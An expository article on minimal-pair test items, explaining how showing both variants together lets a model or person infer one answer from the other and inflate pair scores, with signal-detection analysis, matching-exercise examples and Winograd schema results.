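# Showing minimal-pair test variants together or separately, and the elimination shortcut

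## Minimal pairs and how one answer can give away the other

A minimal pair is two test items, called variants or twins, that differ in one small detail and have different correct answers. Researchers build such pairs to test whether an AI model responds to the detail that determines the answer or to other wording that happens to go along with the answer. A tester can show a model both variants together or show each one without any trace of the other. This choice changes the test, because a model that sees both variants and can tell that their answers must differ has to solve only one of them.

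Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a reading test as an alternative to the Turing test, and its best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big. It is the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and the answer becomes the suitcase. Both sentences name the same two objects in the same order, and "big" turns up in much the same company as "small", so a program that goes by word order or word statistics will tend to pick the same object both times and get one of them wrong. (The challenge itself shows a contestant only one sentence of each pair.)

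*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to ten existing language datasets. The researchers edited test items by hand, making small changes that usually changed the correct answer. For example, a caption about two chow dogs, true of its photographs, becomes false when "two" is replaced with "three". Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues attributed this to gaps in ordinary datasets. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears where the first sentence entails the second, so a model can do well by treating "cat" as a sign of contradiction. A small edit changes the correct answer but leaves such cues in place, so a model can't rely on them to get both versions right.

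The difference can be even smaller in computer-generated items. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, ask whether a product record meets a buyer's conditions, including that price plus shipping total less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The total is 500.83 in one variant and 500.85 in the other, and nothing else relevant changes.

### The pair score

The usual measure for such a test is the pair score, the share of pairs in which the model answers both variants correctly. Zhuang and colleagues call it pair accuracy, and Gardner and colleagues call it contrast consistency. Both also apply it to larger groups, where a single error makes the whole group count as wrong.

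The pair score is mainly useful for detecting models whose answers don't depend on the item. A model that answers "yes" to every product record gets exactly half the items right, because "yes" is correct for one variant of each pair. It gets no pairs right, because the other variant always needs a "no". Random guessing between the two answers also gets 50% of items right on average, but it gets 25% of pairs. The pair score therefore ranks the constant answerer below the guesser, which seems right, since the guesser sometimes gives the two variants different answers.

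Few models are that crude, but many have a default answer that they tend to give whatever the item says. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a model to reject false mathematical statements. The official test of that skill contains only false statements, so a model that always answers "false" gets full marks. Their trained model rose from 40% to 87% on one version of the test, but they don't take that figure at face value. On a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, where always answering "false" earns 50%, the model answered "false" 27.5 percentage points more often for false statements than for true ones. Pairs can also catch a system that ignores a whole channel of input. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice agents, the variants of an item share one transcript and differ only in delivery or background sound, so an agent that ignores the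 audio must act identically on all of them.

A model's pair score depends on which items it gets wrong as well as how many. If a model gets a share A₀ of the first variants right and A₁ of the second, its pair score can lie anywhere from max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) to min(A₀, A₁). *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives these bounds for two presentations of a question with one shared answer, and they also hold for minimal pairs because they depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong. A model with 75% accuracy on both variants has a pair score of 75% if its errors on the two variants fall in the same pairs, and 50% if they fall in different pairs.

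On a question with two possible answers, a model that gets exactly one variant of a pair wrong has given the same answer to both. If it gets both wrong, it has told the variants apart but given each the other's correct answer, which makes a reversed pair. The share of reversed pairs is 1 − 2A + P, where A is item accuracy averaged over both variants and P is the share of pairs with both variants right. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored the language model RoBERTa-large on Winograd sentences one by one and found that it got 89.7% of items right and both variants right in 79.4% of pairs. If both figures cover the same pairs, as they appear to, the formula gives zero, meaning that RoBERTa never swapped the answers and chose the same object twice in every pair it failed.

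Feng (2026) found something similar in *JevBench*, a test of 21 small models that return a probability for each permitted answer. Feng asked the models yes-or-no questions and templated negations of those questions. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one, but in 468 tests they did not. In 87% of those failures, both probabilities were on the same side of one half, so the model in effect gave the same answer to a question and its negation. A rule that the two answers must differ would hide this failure.

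### Separate and shared contexts

A model's context is everything available to it when it answers. In independent presentation, the model answers each variant in a fresh context that contains neither the other variant nor its answer. In joint presentation, the context contains both variants, or one variant and its answer, when the model answers.

Testers put several questions in one context mainly to save computation. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, offers three ways to present questions. Single-item presentation opens a new context for every question. Battery presentation puts all the questions into one prompt. Sequential presentation asks them one after another in a single conversation, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context. Only single-item presentation keeps each answer independent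 of the other questions. In a survey of 16 questions with 7,530 simulated respondents, Llama-3.3-70B took about an hour and a half with battery presentation and nearly three and a half hours with single-item presentation.

The model's answers also changed with the battery, and their spread came about 8% closer to that of real respondents. Elimination cannot be the cause, because survey questions of this kind have no correct answers and no rule that two answers must differ. *SCBO* (2026), a method for simulated surveys, relies on a likelier cause. A model writes its answers to a shared prompt as one continuous text, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. That dependence may be welcome in a survey, since a real person's answers are related to each other, but in a minimal-pair test it leaks information from one answer to the next.

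A "batch" can mean several questions in one prompt or several prompts that the hardware processes at the same time. In *GLiDE* (2026), a model for quick decisions, each question in a batch forms its own sequence, and no answer affects another. A tester who wants exactly one of several answers to be "yes" has to impose that constraint afterwards or ask a single joint question. Feng checked whether answers affected one another in the 21 models by asking the same question alone, alongside different sets of other questions, and with the order reversed. Nineteen models passed every test. The other two put all the questions into one prompt, and when Feng reversed the order, their answers stayed within 0.05 of the original probability in only 4% and 12.5% of tests.

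Test questions can also share context that isn't in the prompt the tester wrote. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, studied a system that stores its reasoning on each question and looks it up for similar questions. On one repeated run, all 100 questions already had stored reasoning from earlier runs, so the system could retrieve its own previous conclusions. Correcting for this lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. The study used repeated questions rather than minimal pairs. Minimal pairs could have the same problem, because the system looks up reasoning by similarity and the two questions may differ by only a word.

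The last way one answer can give away another is through training on the test set. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, work with groups of images and captions in which each caption belongs to exactly one image. Their method has the model score every combination, picks the best one-to-one assignment in each group, trains the model on the assignments with the widest margins, and repeats the cycle over the whole test set. It uses no labels, but it does use the matching constraint, the rule that each answer belongs to exactly one item of a group. That rule gives information about the answers, because fixing some determines the rest. Klein and Nabi (2020), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Commonsense Reasoning*, had already trained the language model BERT on unlabelled twin sentences with little more to go on than the requirement that the answers differ. It reached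 69.6% on the Winograd sentences, against 62.6% for the earlier unlabelled method they took as the state of the art. They attribute this to the model combining weak signals across the pair when neither sentence gives a strong one. Their training sentences were separate from the test, whereas *Test-Time Matching* applies the constraint to the same items that count towards the score.

### Comparison by the scoring rule

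A tester can present each variant separately and compare the results afterwards. This is easy to mistake for joint presentation, because both produce a number about pairs that is higher than the pair score. However, the model sees the variants together only in joint presentation.

Zhuang and colleagues report both measures for one model, Perplexity Decider, which returns a probability for each option. Across 2,400 pairs, it gave "yes" a higher probability on the "yes" variant than on the "no" variant in 92.3% of cases, but it answered both variants correctly in only 74.1%. For the two shopping records, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 on the "yes" variant and 0.84 on the "no" variant, so it ranked them correctly but answered "yes" to both. The model received each record separately, and the scoring script then compared the two probabilities, which requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no".

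The Euston results show most clearly how much a rule of this kind can add. Cheng and colleagues scored the verdicts on the 200 true and 200 false statements pair by pair, giving half a point whenever both members of a pair received the same verdict. The trained model scored 64.0%. It gave different verdicts on 41% of pairs and had them the right way round in 84.1% of those, so its strict pair score was about 34%. Nearly 30 of the 64 points came from pairs in which the model gave both statements the same verdict. A model that always answered "false" would score 50% under this rule.

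The choice of matching rule has a similar effect, even when the similarity scores are the same. For two images and two captions, Zhu and colleagues start from a strict rule that requires each correct pairing to outscore both wrong ones. Random scores meet it one time in six. Their alternative requires only that the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones, which happens half the time with random scores.

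None of this changes the answers, which stay on file as the model gave them. Anyone who distrusts the comparison can compute the strict pair score from the same records. Joint presentation leaves no such records, because the model never answers the variants separately.

### What elimination is worth

A test-taker uses the elimination shortcut when it answers one variant and then infers the answer to the other from the rule that the two must differ. To see how large the effect is, suppose a test-taker knows the answer to each variant with probability k, independently of the other variant. It can tell when it knows an answer, and otherwise it guesses between two answers.

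Suppose a model can work out the answer to a variant with probability k and otherwise guesses between two options. It answers a single variant correctly with probability k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2. If the two variants are shown separately and the results are independent, the pair score (the probability of getting both right) is ((1 + k)/2)².

Now suppose the model is given both variants together and uses elimination. If it can answer at least one without guessing, it gets both right. The probability that it can answer neither without guessing is (1 − k)². In that case, it guesses one answer and gives the opposite answer for the other variant, which works half the time. The pair score is therefore 1 − (1 − k)²/2.

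A cruder policy is to answer the first variant, by knowledge or by guess, and give the opposite answer to the second without reading it. Both answers are then correct exactly when the first is, so the pair score equals the single-item accuracy, (1 + k)/2.

| k | Item accuracy, asked separately | Pair score, asked separately | Pair score, first answer inverted | Pair score, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
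| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Elimination raises the pair score most at k = 1/3, from 0.44 to 0.78. It can also make a tester overestimate the model. A model that can answer 20% of the variants without guessing or elimination gets a pair score of 0.68, and a tester who assumes it answered each variant independently would infer that the figure is about 65%.

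Inversion raises the pair score without producing any additional correct answers. A test-taker at k = 0.5 gets 75% of items right with or without it, but inversion gathers the correct answers into complete pairs, and the pair score counts only complete pairs.

Real pairs depart from these assumptions in ways that can make elimination help more or less. If one variant is easy and the other hopeless, so that the test-taker always knows the first and never the second, the pair score is 0.50 with separate questions and 1 with elimination. Knowledge of the two variants may also be linked, since anyone who understands why a big trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase probably also understands why a small suitcase can't hold it. If the test-taker knows either both answers or neither, elimination improves only the guessing, and at k = 0.5 the pair score rises from 0.63 to 0.75 instead of from 0.56 to 0.88.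 The shortcut should therefore matter most where the variants differ most in difficulty. It is also generous to assume that the test-taker can tell which answers it knows, and a model that trusts the wrong one of its two answers will gain less than the table shows.

The constant answerer is the worst case for the tester. When the variants are shown separately, it answers "yes" to both and has a pair score of 0. When they are shown together, it may learn that exactly one variant of each pair deserves a "yes", whether from the instructions, from worked examples or from seeing two nearly identical questions side by side. It then has to give one "yes" and one "no", and if the order of the variants is random, it will be right in about half the pairs. Its score rises from 0 to about 0.5 although it still has no grasp of the items, and this is the credit that pair scoring was meant to withhold.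 A fixed order is worse. If the "yes" variant always comes first, a model that gives its default "yes" first and then switches to "no" gets every pair right.

The drawback of elimination and inversion is more reversed pairs, in which both answers are wrong. When a model inverts its first answer to get the second, an error on the first makes the second wrong too, whereas errors on separately answered variants don't affect each other. The test-taker above reverses ((1 − k)/2)² of its pairs when answering separately. Elimination doubles that to (1 − k)²/2, and plain inversion raises it to (1 − k)/2. At k = 0.5, plain inversion reverses a quarter of all pairs, compared with a sixteenth for separate answering. Neither elimination nor inversion produces pairs with the same answer twice, which are the only kind of failure in the RoBERTa figures.

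### Elimination, comparison and influence

Elimination is one possible effect of showing variants in the same context. A model that has answered one variant and is using a rule that the answers differ can answer the second without examining it, so elimination works whatever the items are about.

Direct comparison, unlike elimination, uses both variants. A model that sees the two shopping records together can notice that shipping costs 24.03 kronor in one and 24.05 in the other, and that the record with the smaller fee is more likely to stay within a limit on the total. If it also knows that one record passes and one fails, it can answer both correctly without adding the fee to the price or checking the limit's value. Testers sometimes want to measure this ability to tell which of two items has more of some property, but a model can have it without being able to judge either item by itself.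 It is hard to tell elimination from comparison by the score, since both produce one "yes" and one "no" per pair.

The first answer can influence the second even if the model uses no rule about the pair. Once the first answer is in the context, the model may repeat it to stay consistent or move away from it. This may partly explain the shifts that Kreutner and colleagues measured in survey answers. The influence can also lower the pair score. If the model repeats its first answer when the correct answers differ, it fails the pair, so it can score lower when the variants are shown together than when they are shown separately.

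## Tests on people: one item at a time or two side by side

Psychologists faced the choice between separate and joint presentation long before anyone tested a language model, and they can use signal detection theory to calculate how much it matters. Researchers developed the theory in the early 1950s for tasks such as spotting a faint light. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, used it to predict the results of yes/no and forced-choice experiments. The standard texts are a 1966 book by Green and Swets and a later manual by Macmillan and Creelman, *Detection Theory*.

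### Yes/no trials

In a yes/no trial, a person sees one item and says whether it belongs to a class. In a memory test, for example, someone studies a set of faces and later sees old and new faces one at a time, answering "old" or "new" to each. The theory assumes that every face produces some amount of evidence, here a feeling of familiarity. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but a few new ones feel familiar by chance and a few old ones don't. The person answers "old" when the familiarity exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

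Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for old items and the average for new ones, measured in standard deviations. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. A person who can't tell old from new has a d′ of zero. The position of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the person leans towards "old", which amounts to a default answer.

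Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example in which the usual accuracy score is misleading. One person gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new faces right. Another gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones. The second person's overall accuracy is lower, at 74%, which suggests a worse memory. But both have a d′ of 2, and their accuracy differs because the second person's criterion is one standard deviation lower. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a similar problem in medicine, recalling a 1949 address on radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria.

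The criterion affects the pair score even more than it affects accuracy. If the answers to an old face and a new face are independent, Wixted's first person gets both right 71% of the time (0.84 × 0.84) and the second 49% of the time (0.98 × 0.50).

### Forced-choice trials

In a two-alternative forced-choice trial, a person sees an old item and a new item together, knows that there is one of each, and has to pick the old one. This is a relative judgement, meaning a judgement about which item has more of some property. The person just picks the item with more evidence of being old, so they don't need a criterion. A yes/no trial calls for an absolute judgement about a single item, so the person also needs a criterion for how much evidence is enough to say yes.

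The two formats also differ in the errors they allow. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, point out that someone who knows there is one item of each kind gets either both right or both wrong. Every wrong answer in a forced-choice test therefore misclassifies both items.

The theory gives a formula for each format. Suppose the evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for new items and d′ for old items. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

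In the forced-choice trial, the person is right when the old item's evidence minus the new item's evidence is above zero. This difference has a mean of d′. If the two amounts vary independently, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the person is right is therefore Φ(d′/√2).

In separate yes/no trials with the criterion at the midpoint, d′/2, the person recognises the old item unless its evidence falls more than d′/2 below its average, so the probability of recognising it is Φ(d′/2). By symmetry, the person rejects the new item with the same probability, so the chance of getting both right is Φ(d′/2)². If the criterion is c away from the midpoint, this chance becomes Φ(d′/2 − c) × Φ(d′/2 + c).

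For d′ = 1, the forced-choice formula gives an accuracy of Φ(0.71), or 0.76. Accuracy on each separate trial is 0.69, so the chance of getting both right is 0.69 squared, or 0.48. Moving the criterion by one standard deviation in either direction raises accuracy on one kind of item to 0.93 and lowers it on the other to 0.31. The chance of getting both right then falls to 0.29, while forced-choice accuracy stays at 0.76.

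| d′ | Criterion shift | Item accuracy, asked separately | Pair score, asked separately | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows for d′ = 1, yet the separate pair score ranges from 0.48 down to 0.07. A high forced-choice score shows that a person can put two items in the right order, but not where they would set a threshold for a single item or whether that threshold would be sensible.

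In this model, eliminating one item can give the same answers as comparing the two. Suppose a person answers the item whose evidence is further from the criterion, then gives the other item the opposite answer. If the chosen item's evidence is above the criterion, it must be greater than the other item's, and if it is below, it must be smaller. The result is therefore always the same as picking the item with more evidence, wherever the criterion is. A person who simply answers the first item and gives the second the opposite answer ignores the second item's evidence and gets only 0.69 of pairs right at d′ = 1.

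Forced choice has its own bias, position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. Suppose d′ = 1 and a person picks the left item unless the right one has at least one standard deviation more evidence. This person will be right in 92% of trials with the old item on the left and 50% of trials with it on the right, or 71% overall, compared with 76% without the bias. A shift of the same size lowers the separate pair score much more. However, position bias can't be estimated from yes/no answers. *Question about criterion in 2AFC designs* (Divenyi, 2013) reproduces Macmillan and Creelman's warning that bias in one task doesn't predict bias in the other.

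### Why similar items widen the gap

The √2 in the formula depends on the two items' evidence varying independently, which is reasonable for two unrelated faces but doubtful for a minimal pair. Suppose someone studies a picture of an umbrella and is then tested on that picture and one of a very similar umbrella. If they own an umbrella like these, both pictures will feel more familiar than usual. The extra familiarity cancels out when the pictures are compared side by side, but in separate trials it pushes both answers towards "old", which is wrong for the picture they didn't study.

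If the correlation between the two items' evidence is r, forced-choice accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))). With d′ = 1, increasing r from 0 to 0.5 raises forced-choice accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84 and lowers the separate-trial pair score from 0.48 to 0.42. As r approaches 1, forced-choice accuracy approaches 1 and the separate-trial pair score approaches 0.38. The person's ability to judge a single item does not change with r.

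The more closely two variants resemble each other, the more a joint test can overstate the test-taker's ability. Strongly shared variation also makes reversed pairs rare in separate trials, because the right item nearly always has more evidence even when both items fall on the same side of the criterion. RoBERTa's failures on the Winograd sentences, where it chose the same object twice, fit that pattern.

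A tester can measure ordering without showing the items together. In a rating task, people see one item at a time and say how sure they are that it is old. The tester then plots the share of old items accepted against the share of new items accepted at every possible cut-off, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the area under this curve is the proportion of correct choices to expect if people saw an old and a new item together, so an area of 0.90 corresponds to 90% correct. Zhuang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their model's separate probabilities, but they compared the two variants within each pair, whereas the ROC area compares every old item with every new one.

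### Memory tests that used both formats

Trelle, Henson and colleagues (2017), in *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*, tested the same people in both formats. In the first experiment, 32 younger and 32 older adults studied 200 pictures of everyday objects in each of two blocks, for three seconds per picture, then counted backwards by sevens for a minute before the test. Every studied object had a lookalike with the same name and much the same shape, colour and pattern. For half of the objects, people saw the original and the lookalike together and had to choose the original. For the rest, they saw only one of the two and said whether they had studied it.

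With the pictures side by side, younger adults chose correctly 88% of the time and older adults 85%. With one picture at a time, both groups recognised 88% of the originals, but the younger adults also accepted 39% of the lookalikes and the older adults 54%. Nobody saw both members of a pair in this yes/no part, so the experiment has no pair score for pictures shown separately. The bounds in the previous section would put that score between 49% and 61% for the younger adults and between 34% and 46% for the older ones, and even the upper limits are far below the side-by-side results.

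The √2 rule explains only part of the gap. The younger adults' average yes/no rates give a d′ of about 1.45, which predicts 85% correct in forced choice, but they got 88%. The older adults' rates give a d′ of about 1.08, which predicts 78%, but they got 85%. These calculations are rough, since the d′ of a group's average rates isn't the average of its members' d′ values. But Trelle and colleagues calculated d′ for each person, apparently with the √2 correction, and also found significantly better performance in forced choice.

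Their explanation is that people use different kinds of memory in the two formats. A lookalike shown alone also feels familiar, so recalling the original and noticing a mismatch helps people reject it. When the original and the lookalike are shown together, people can often just choose the more familiar one. The participants' reports support this to some extent. When they correctly identified the original, they reported relying on specific remembered details more often in the yes/no test, and on familiarity more often in the forced-choice test.

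The second experiment suggests that test format can determine whether a group looks impaired. Trelle and colleagues gave older adults 60 or 180 pictures to study and younger adults 180 or 300. The older adults' forced-choice scores were 88% and 84%, not significantly different from the younger adults' 90% and 87%. In the yes/no test, the older adults still accepted more lookalikes (42% and 45%, against 33% for the younger adults in both conditions), and their d′ was significantly lower. A researcher who had used only forced choice would have concluded that shorter lists removed the age difference. The researchers acknowledge that list length isn't a pure measure of interference, because a longer list also takes more time and may tire people.

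The prediction works better for unrelated words. In *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (2009), Jang, Wixted and Huber had 34 students study 280 words for five seconds each. The test mixed 140 single words, half of them old, with 140 pairs of one old and one new word. Students gave every answer on a six-point confidence scale, so the researchers could estimate how much the evidence varied as well as how far apart the averages were.

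Old words varied more than new ones. In the pooled yes/no data, the averages for old and new words were 1.08 of the new words' standard deviations apart, and the old words' standard deviation was about 1.39 times as large. Replacing the √2 in the formula with √(1 + 1.39²), or 1.71, predicts 74% correct in forced choice, and the students averaged 73%. Jang and colleagues found that this unequal-spread model gave the best joint account of the two formats. The simpler model with the √2 rule did as well at predicting which students would have a high forced-choice d′, but it adequately fitted the yes/no answers of only 61% of the students.

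The simple rule failed in all three recognition experiments in Langley (2006), *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*. Studies of detecting a signal had confirmed the rule, and earlier research had suggested that the conditions in Langley's experiments were ideal for it. The rule helps explain why joint scores are higher, but the evidence from recognition memory doesn't support using it to convert a person's joint score into the score they would have had on separate items, especially when the items are close lookalikes.

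Düvel and Kopiez recommend choosing the format that matches how people encounter the items in real life. In their example, 177 people judged recordings of six musical excerpts one at a time. Each excerpt was recorded once through an original guitar amplifier and once through a digital imitation. Someone who hears a song normally has no second version to compare it with, so a side-by-side test would have measured a skill that listeners rarely use. A forced-choice test would have needed slightly fewer participants to detect an effect of the same size.

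This design still has a problem specific to human subjects, who each hear both versions of an excerpt at different times and may remember the first. Trelle and colleagues avoided this in their yes/no test by showing each person only one member of a pair and varying which one from person to person.

### Matching exercises

Students can use the elimination shortcut in matching exercises. Suppose they have to match the novels *Emma*, *Middlemarch*, *Jane Eyre* and *Dracula* with the authors Jane Austen, George Eliot, Charlotte Brontë and Bram Stoker, using each name once. A student who knows the first three gets *Dracula* right without having heard of it, because Stoker is the only name left. A minimal pair shown jointly is the smallest case of this matching constraint, with two questions and two answers.

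The constraint also distorts lower marks. A student who knows two of the four authors has to guess the other two, and gets either both right or both wrong. Nobody can score exactly three out of four, because one wrong match always puts another name in the wrong place. Guessing adds one mark on average, whether a student guesses every answer or only the ones they don't know, and however long the list is.

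Guides to writing test questions therefore advise against lists of equal length with each answer used once. One common remedy is to add plausible extra answers. With Mary Shelley and Wilkie Collins on the list, the student who doesn't know *Dracula* has three names left and a one-in-three chance. The other is to tell students in the instructions that they can use an answer more than once. Replacing *Middlemarch* with *Persuasion* would make Austen the answer to two questions, so crossing off her name after using it once would lead to a mistake. The table shows the expected marks out of four for a student who guesses every unknown answer at random.

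| Authors known | Four names, each used once | Six names, each used at most once | Four names, reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The original exercise can't distinguish a student who knows three authors from one who knows all four. Adding extra answers or letting students reuse answers separates them, although students can still guess. Extra answers only help if they are believable, because students can immediately cross out absurd ones. Reusable answers only work if students believe that an answer may recur. If a teacher allows reuse but never makes it necessary, students who notice will go back to eliminating answers.

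The same leak can occur between questions on different pages of an exam. One question might ask which gas plants take in during photosynthesis, while a later one begins, "When plants take in carbon dioxide during photosynthesis, ...". Organisations that build exams from large question banks call such questions "enemy items" and don't put them together in one candidate's exam. They commonly treat near-identical versions of a question as enemies too, even when neither states the other's answer.

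Besides giving away marks, two questions that reveal each other's answers break an assumption in the statistical models behind many large exams. These models assume that, among candidates of equal ability, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. The two questions count as separate evidence about the candidate although the second adds little to the first, so the exam appears more precise than it is. Test builders can still use both versions by putting them on different forms, which shows how hard each version is but not how many candidates would have got both right.

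## Winograd schemas: a test that shows one sentence of each pair

The Winograd Schema Challenge never gives a contestant both sentences of a twin pair, much as exam builders keep enemy items off the same test. Levesque and colleagues write each schema as a sentence with a gap, a question and two possible answers. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so ___", the special word "weak" makes "he" refer to the man, and the alternate word "heavy" makes "he" refer to the son. The two words don't have to be opposites, but swapping them must change the answer and leave a natural sentence.

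The words alone also mustn't give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails as a schema because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. Other attempts fail because only one sentence of the pair has a clear answer. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner is clearly Bill, but if "jealous" is changed to "pleased", either man could have won. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis, who wrote most of the published schemas, managed about three an hour.

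### The random draw

Levesque and colleagues would make a test by choosing at random between the special word and the alternate in every schema. Their reason was that a computer can assemble and mark a new test without an expert judge, because each schema contains both questions and both answers. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original designers, later gave a statistical reason. A rule such as "choose whoever the sentence mentions last" is right for one sentence of a pair and wrong for the other, so with a random draw it has exactly a 50% chance of success.

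The draw also stops a contestant from answering the easier twin and inverting the result, although that wasn't the reason they gave. A contestant could still invent the missing twin by replacing "weak" with "heavy". But it would have to know that "heavy" changes the answer, which takes much the same understanding as the original question. (Levesque and colleagues did suggest publishing all the words in a test beforehand, including the unused alternates, which would have made the search a little easier.)

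Some schemas resemble each other even though they aren't twins. In one schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, and "he" is either generous or grateful. In the next, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either hurt or ungrateful. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* includes both and sees no serious drawback in doing so. The test draws a sentence at random from each schema separately, so the answer to one doesn't restrict the answer to the other, and elimination doesn't help.

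The one-sentence rule suits a contest, where the organisers give contestants a file of questions and a contestant's program can search the whole file for twins. Researchers who run the model themselves can use both twins if they put each in a fresh context, because the model then can't get one answer by inverting the other.

When a test shows only one sentence of each pair, researchers can calculate only bounds on the pair score. A model that gets 70% of the drawn sentences right could have a pair score anywhere from 40% to 70%, while one that gets 98% right must fall between 96% and 98%. The designers wanted contestants to score close to 100%, so this uncertainty would have mattered little in judging a winner, but it matters much more when researchers compare models that are far from perfect.

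No contest used the rule on schemas. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the only contest, held in 2016, began with an entry test of 60 ordinary pronoun questions, on which the best system scored 58%. Researchers instead ran their models on the published collection, which contains both sentences of each pair, and usually reported the share of sentences answered correctly.

### Scoring both twins

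Elazar and colleagues proposed giving each group of related items the score of its worst member. For twins marked right or wrong, this is the pair score. Their main model, RoBERTa-large, read one sentence at a time, so it had no access to the other twin when it answered. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and took the candidate with the higher score as the model's answer.

They had trained the model on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences that crowd workers wrote for Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (*WINOGRANDE*, 2019). To look for unintended clues, Elazar and colleagues also removed parts of the test sentences. One version deleted both candidates, leaving something like "couldn't lift because he was so weak". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because he was so weak". A model should do no better than chance on either.

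| Text given to the model | Winograd: sentences right | Winograd: pairs right | WinoGrande: sentences right | WinoGrande: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |

The original Winograd sentences clearly still contain clues after the damage. The evidence that WinoGrande sentences do too is weaker. With the candidates deleted, the pair score is six points above the 25% expected from random guessing, but the model also got both twins wrong in about 25% of pairs. It gave the twins different answers 56% of the time, and if it had matched those answers to the right twins only half the time, the pair score would still have been 28%.

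In the whole-sentence results, the two datasets also differ in the kind of mistake. RoBERTa reversed none of the original Winograd pairs but 44 of the 284 WinoGrande pairs (15%). In those 44 pairs, its answer changed with the changed word but was wrong for both sentences, unless the crowd workers' answers were themselves doubtful. A test with one sentence from each pair can't reveal this difference.

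Elazar and colleagues then tested models with no training on such sentences. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer, hid the special word and checked which of the two words the model gave a higher probability. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 78.8% of the original Winograd sentences and 57.6% of the pairs right. On WinoGrande it got 58.7% and 20.8%, and the other five models had lower pair scores. Since all six pair scores were below 25%, Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models were performing randomly.

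That conclusion is too strong for ALBERT. A random guesser gets both twins wrong as often as it gets both right. If ALBERT's two percentages cover the same pairs, it got both twins wrong in only about 3% of pairs and chose the same word for both in 76%. When its choice changed between twins, it was right about six times out of seven. Its low pair score came mostly from a strong preference for one word in each pair, which hid some ability to tell the twins apart.

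All these figures are out of date, since the models are from 2018 and 2019. Kocijan and colleagues report that the best accuracy on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. In most of the studies they list, people scored between 92% and 96% on sentences of this kind. Kocijan and colleagues consider the challenge defeated, but they don't think solving it showed common sense. Models have improved a lot since then, and the schemas no longer separate strong models from people or from one another.

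### Training a model on the rule that twins differ

The one-sentence rule keeps twins apart, but Klein and Nabi put them together to train BERT. Their method hides the pronoun in each sentence and has BERT estimate how likely each candidate is to fill the gap. It then calculates two products:

- X is the probability of "the man" in the "weak" sentence times the probability of "his son" in the "heavy" sentence.
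- Y is the probability of "his son" in the "weak" sentence times the probability of "the man" in the "heavy" sentence.

Training increases X(1 − Y) + Y(1 − X), which is high when one of these assignments is likely and the other is not. The calculation never uses the correct answer. The table shows some values, assuming for simplicity that the two candidates' probabilities add up to one in each sentence.

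| Probability of "the man" with "weak" | Probability of "the man" with "heavy" | Value to increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

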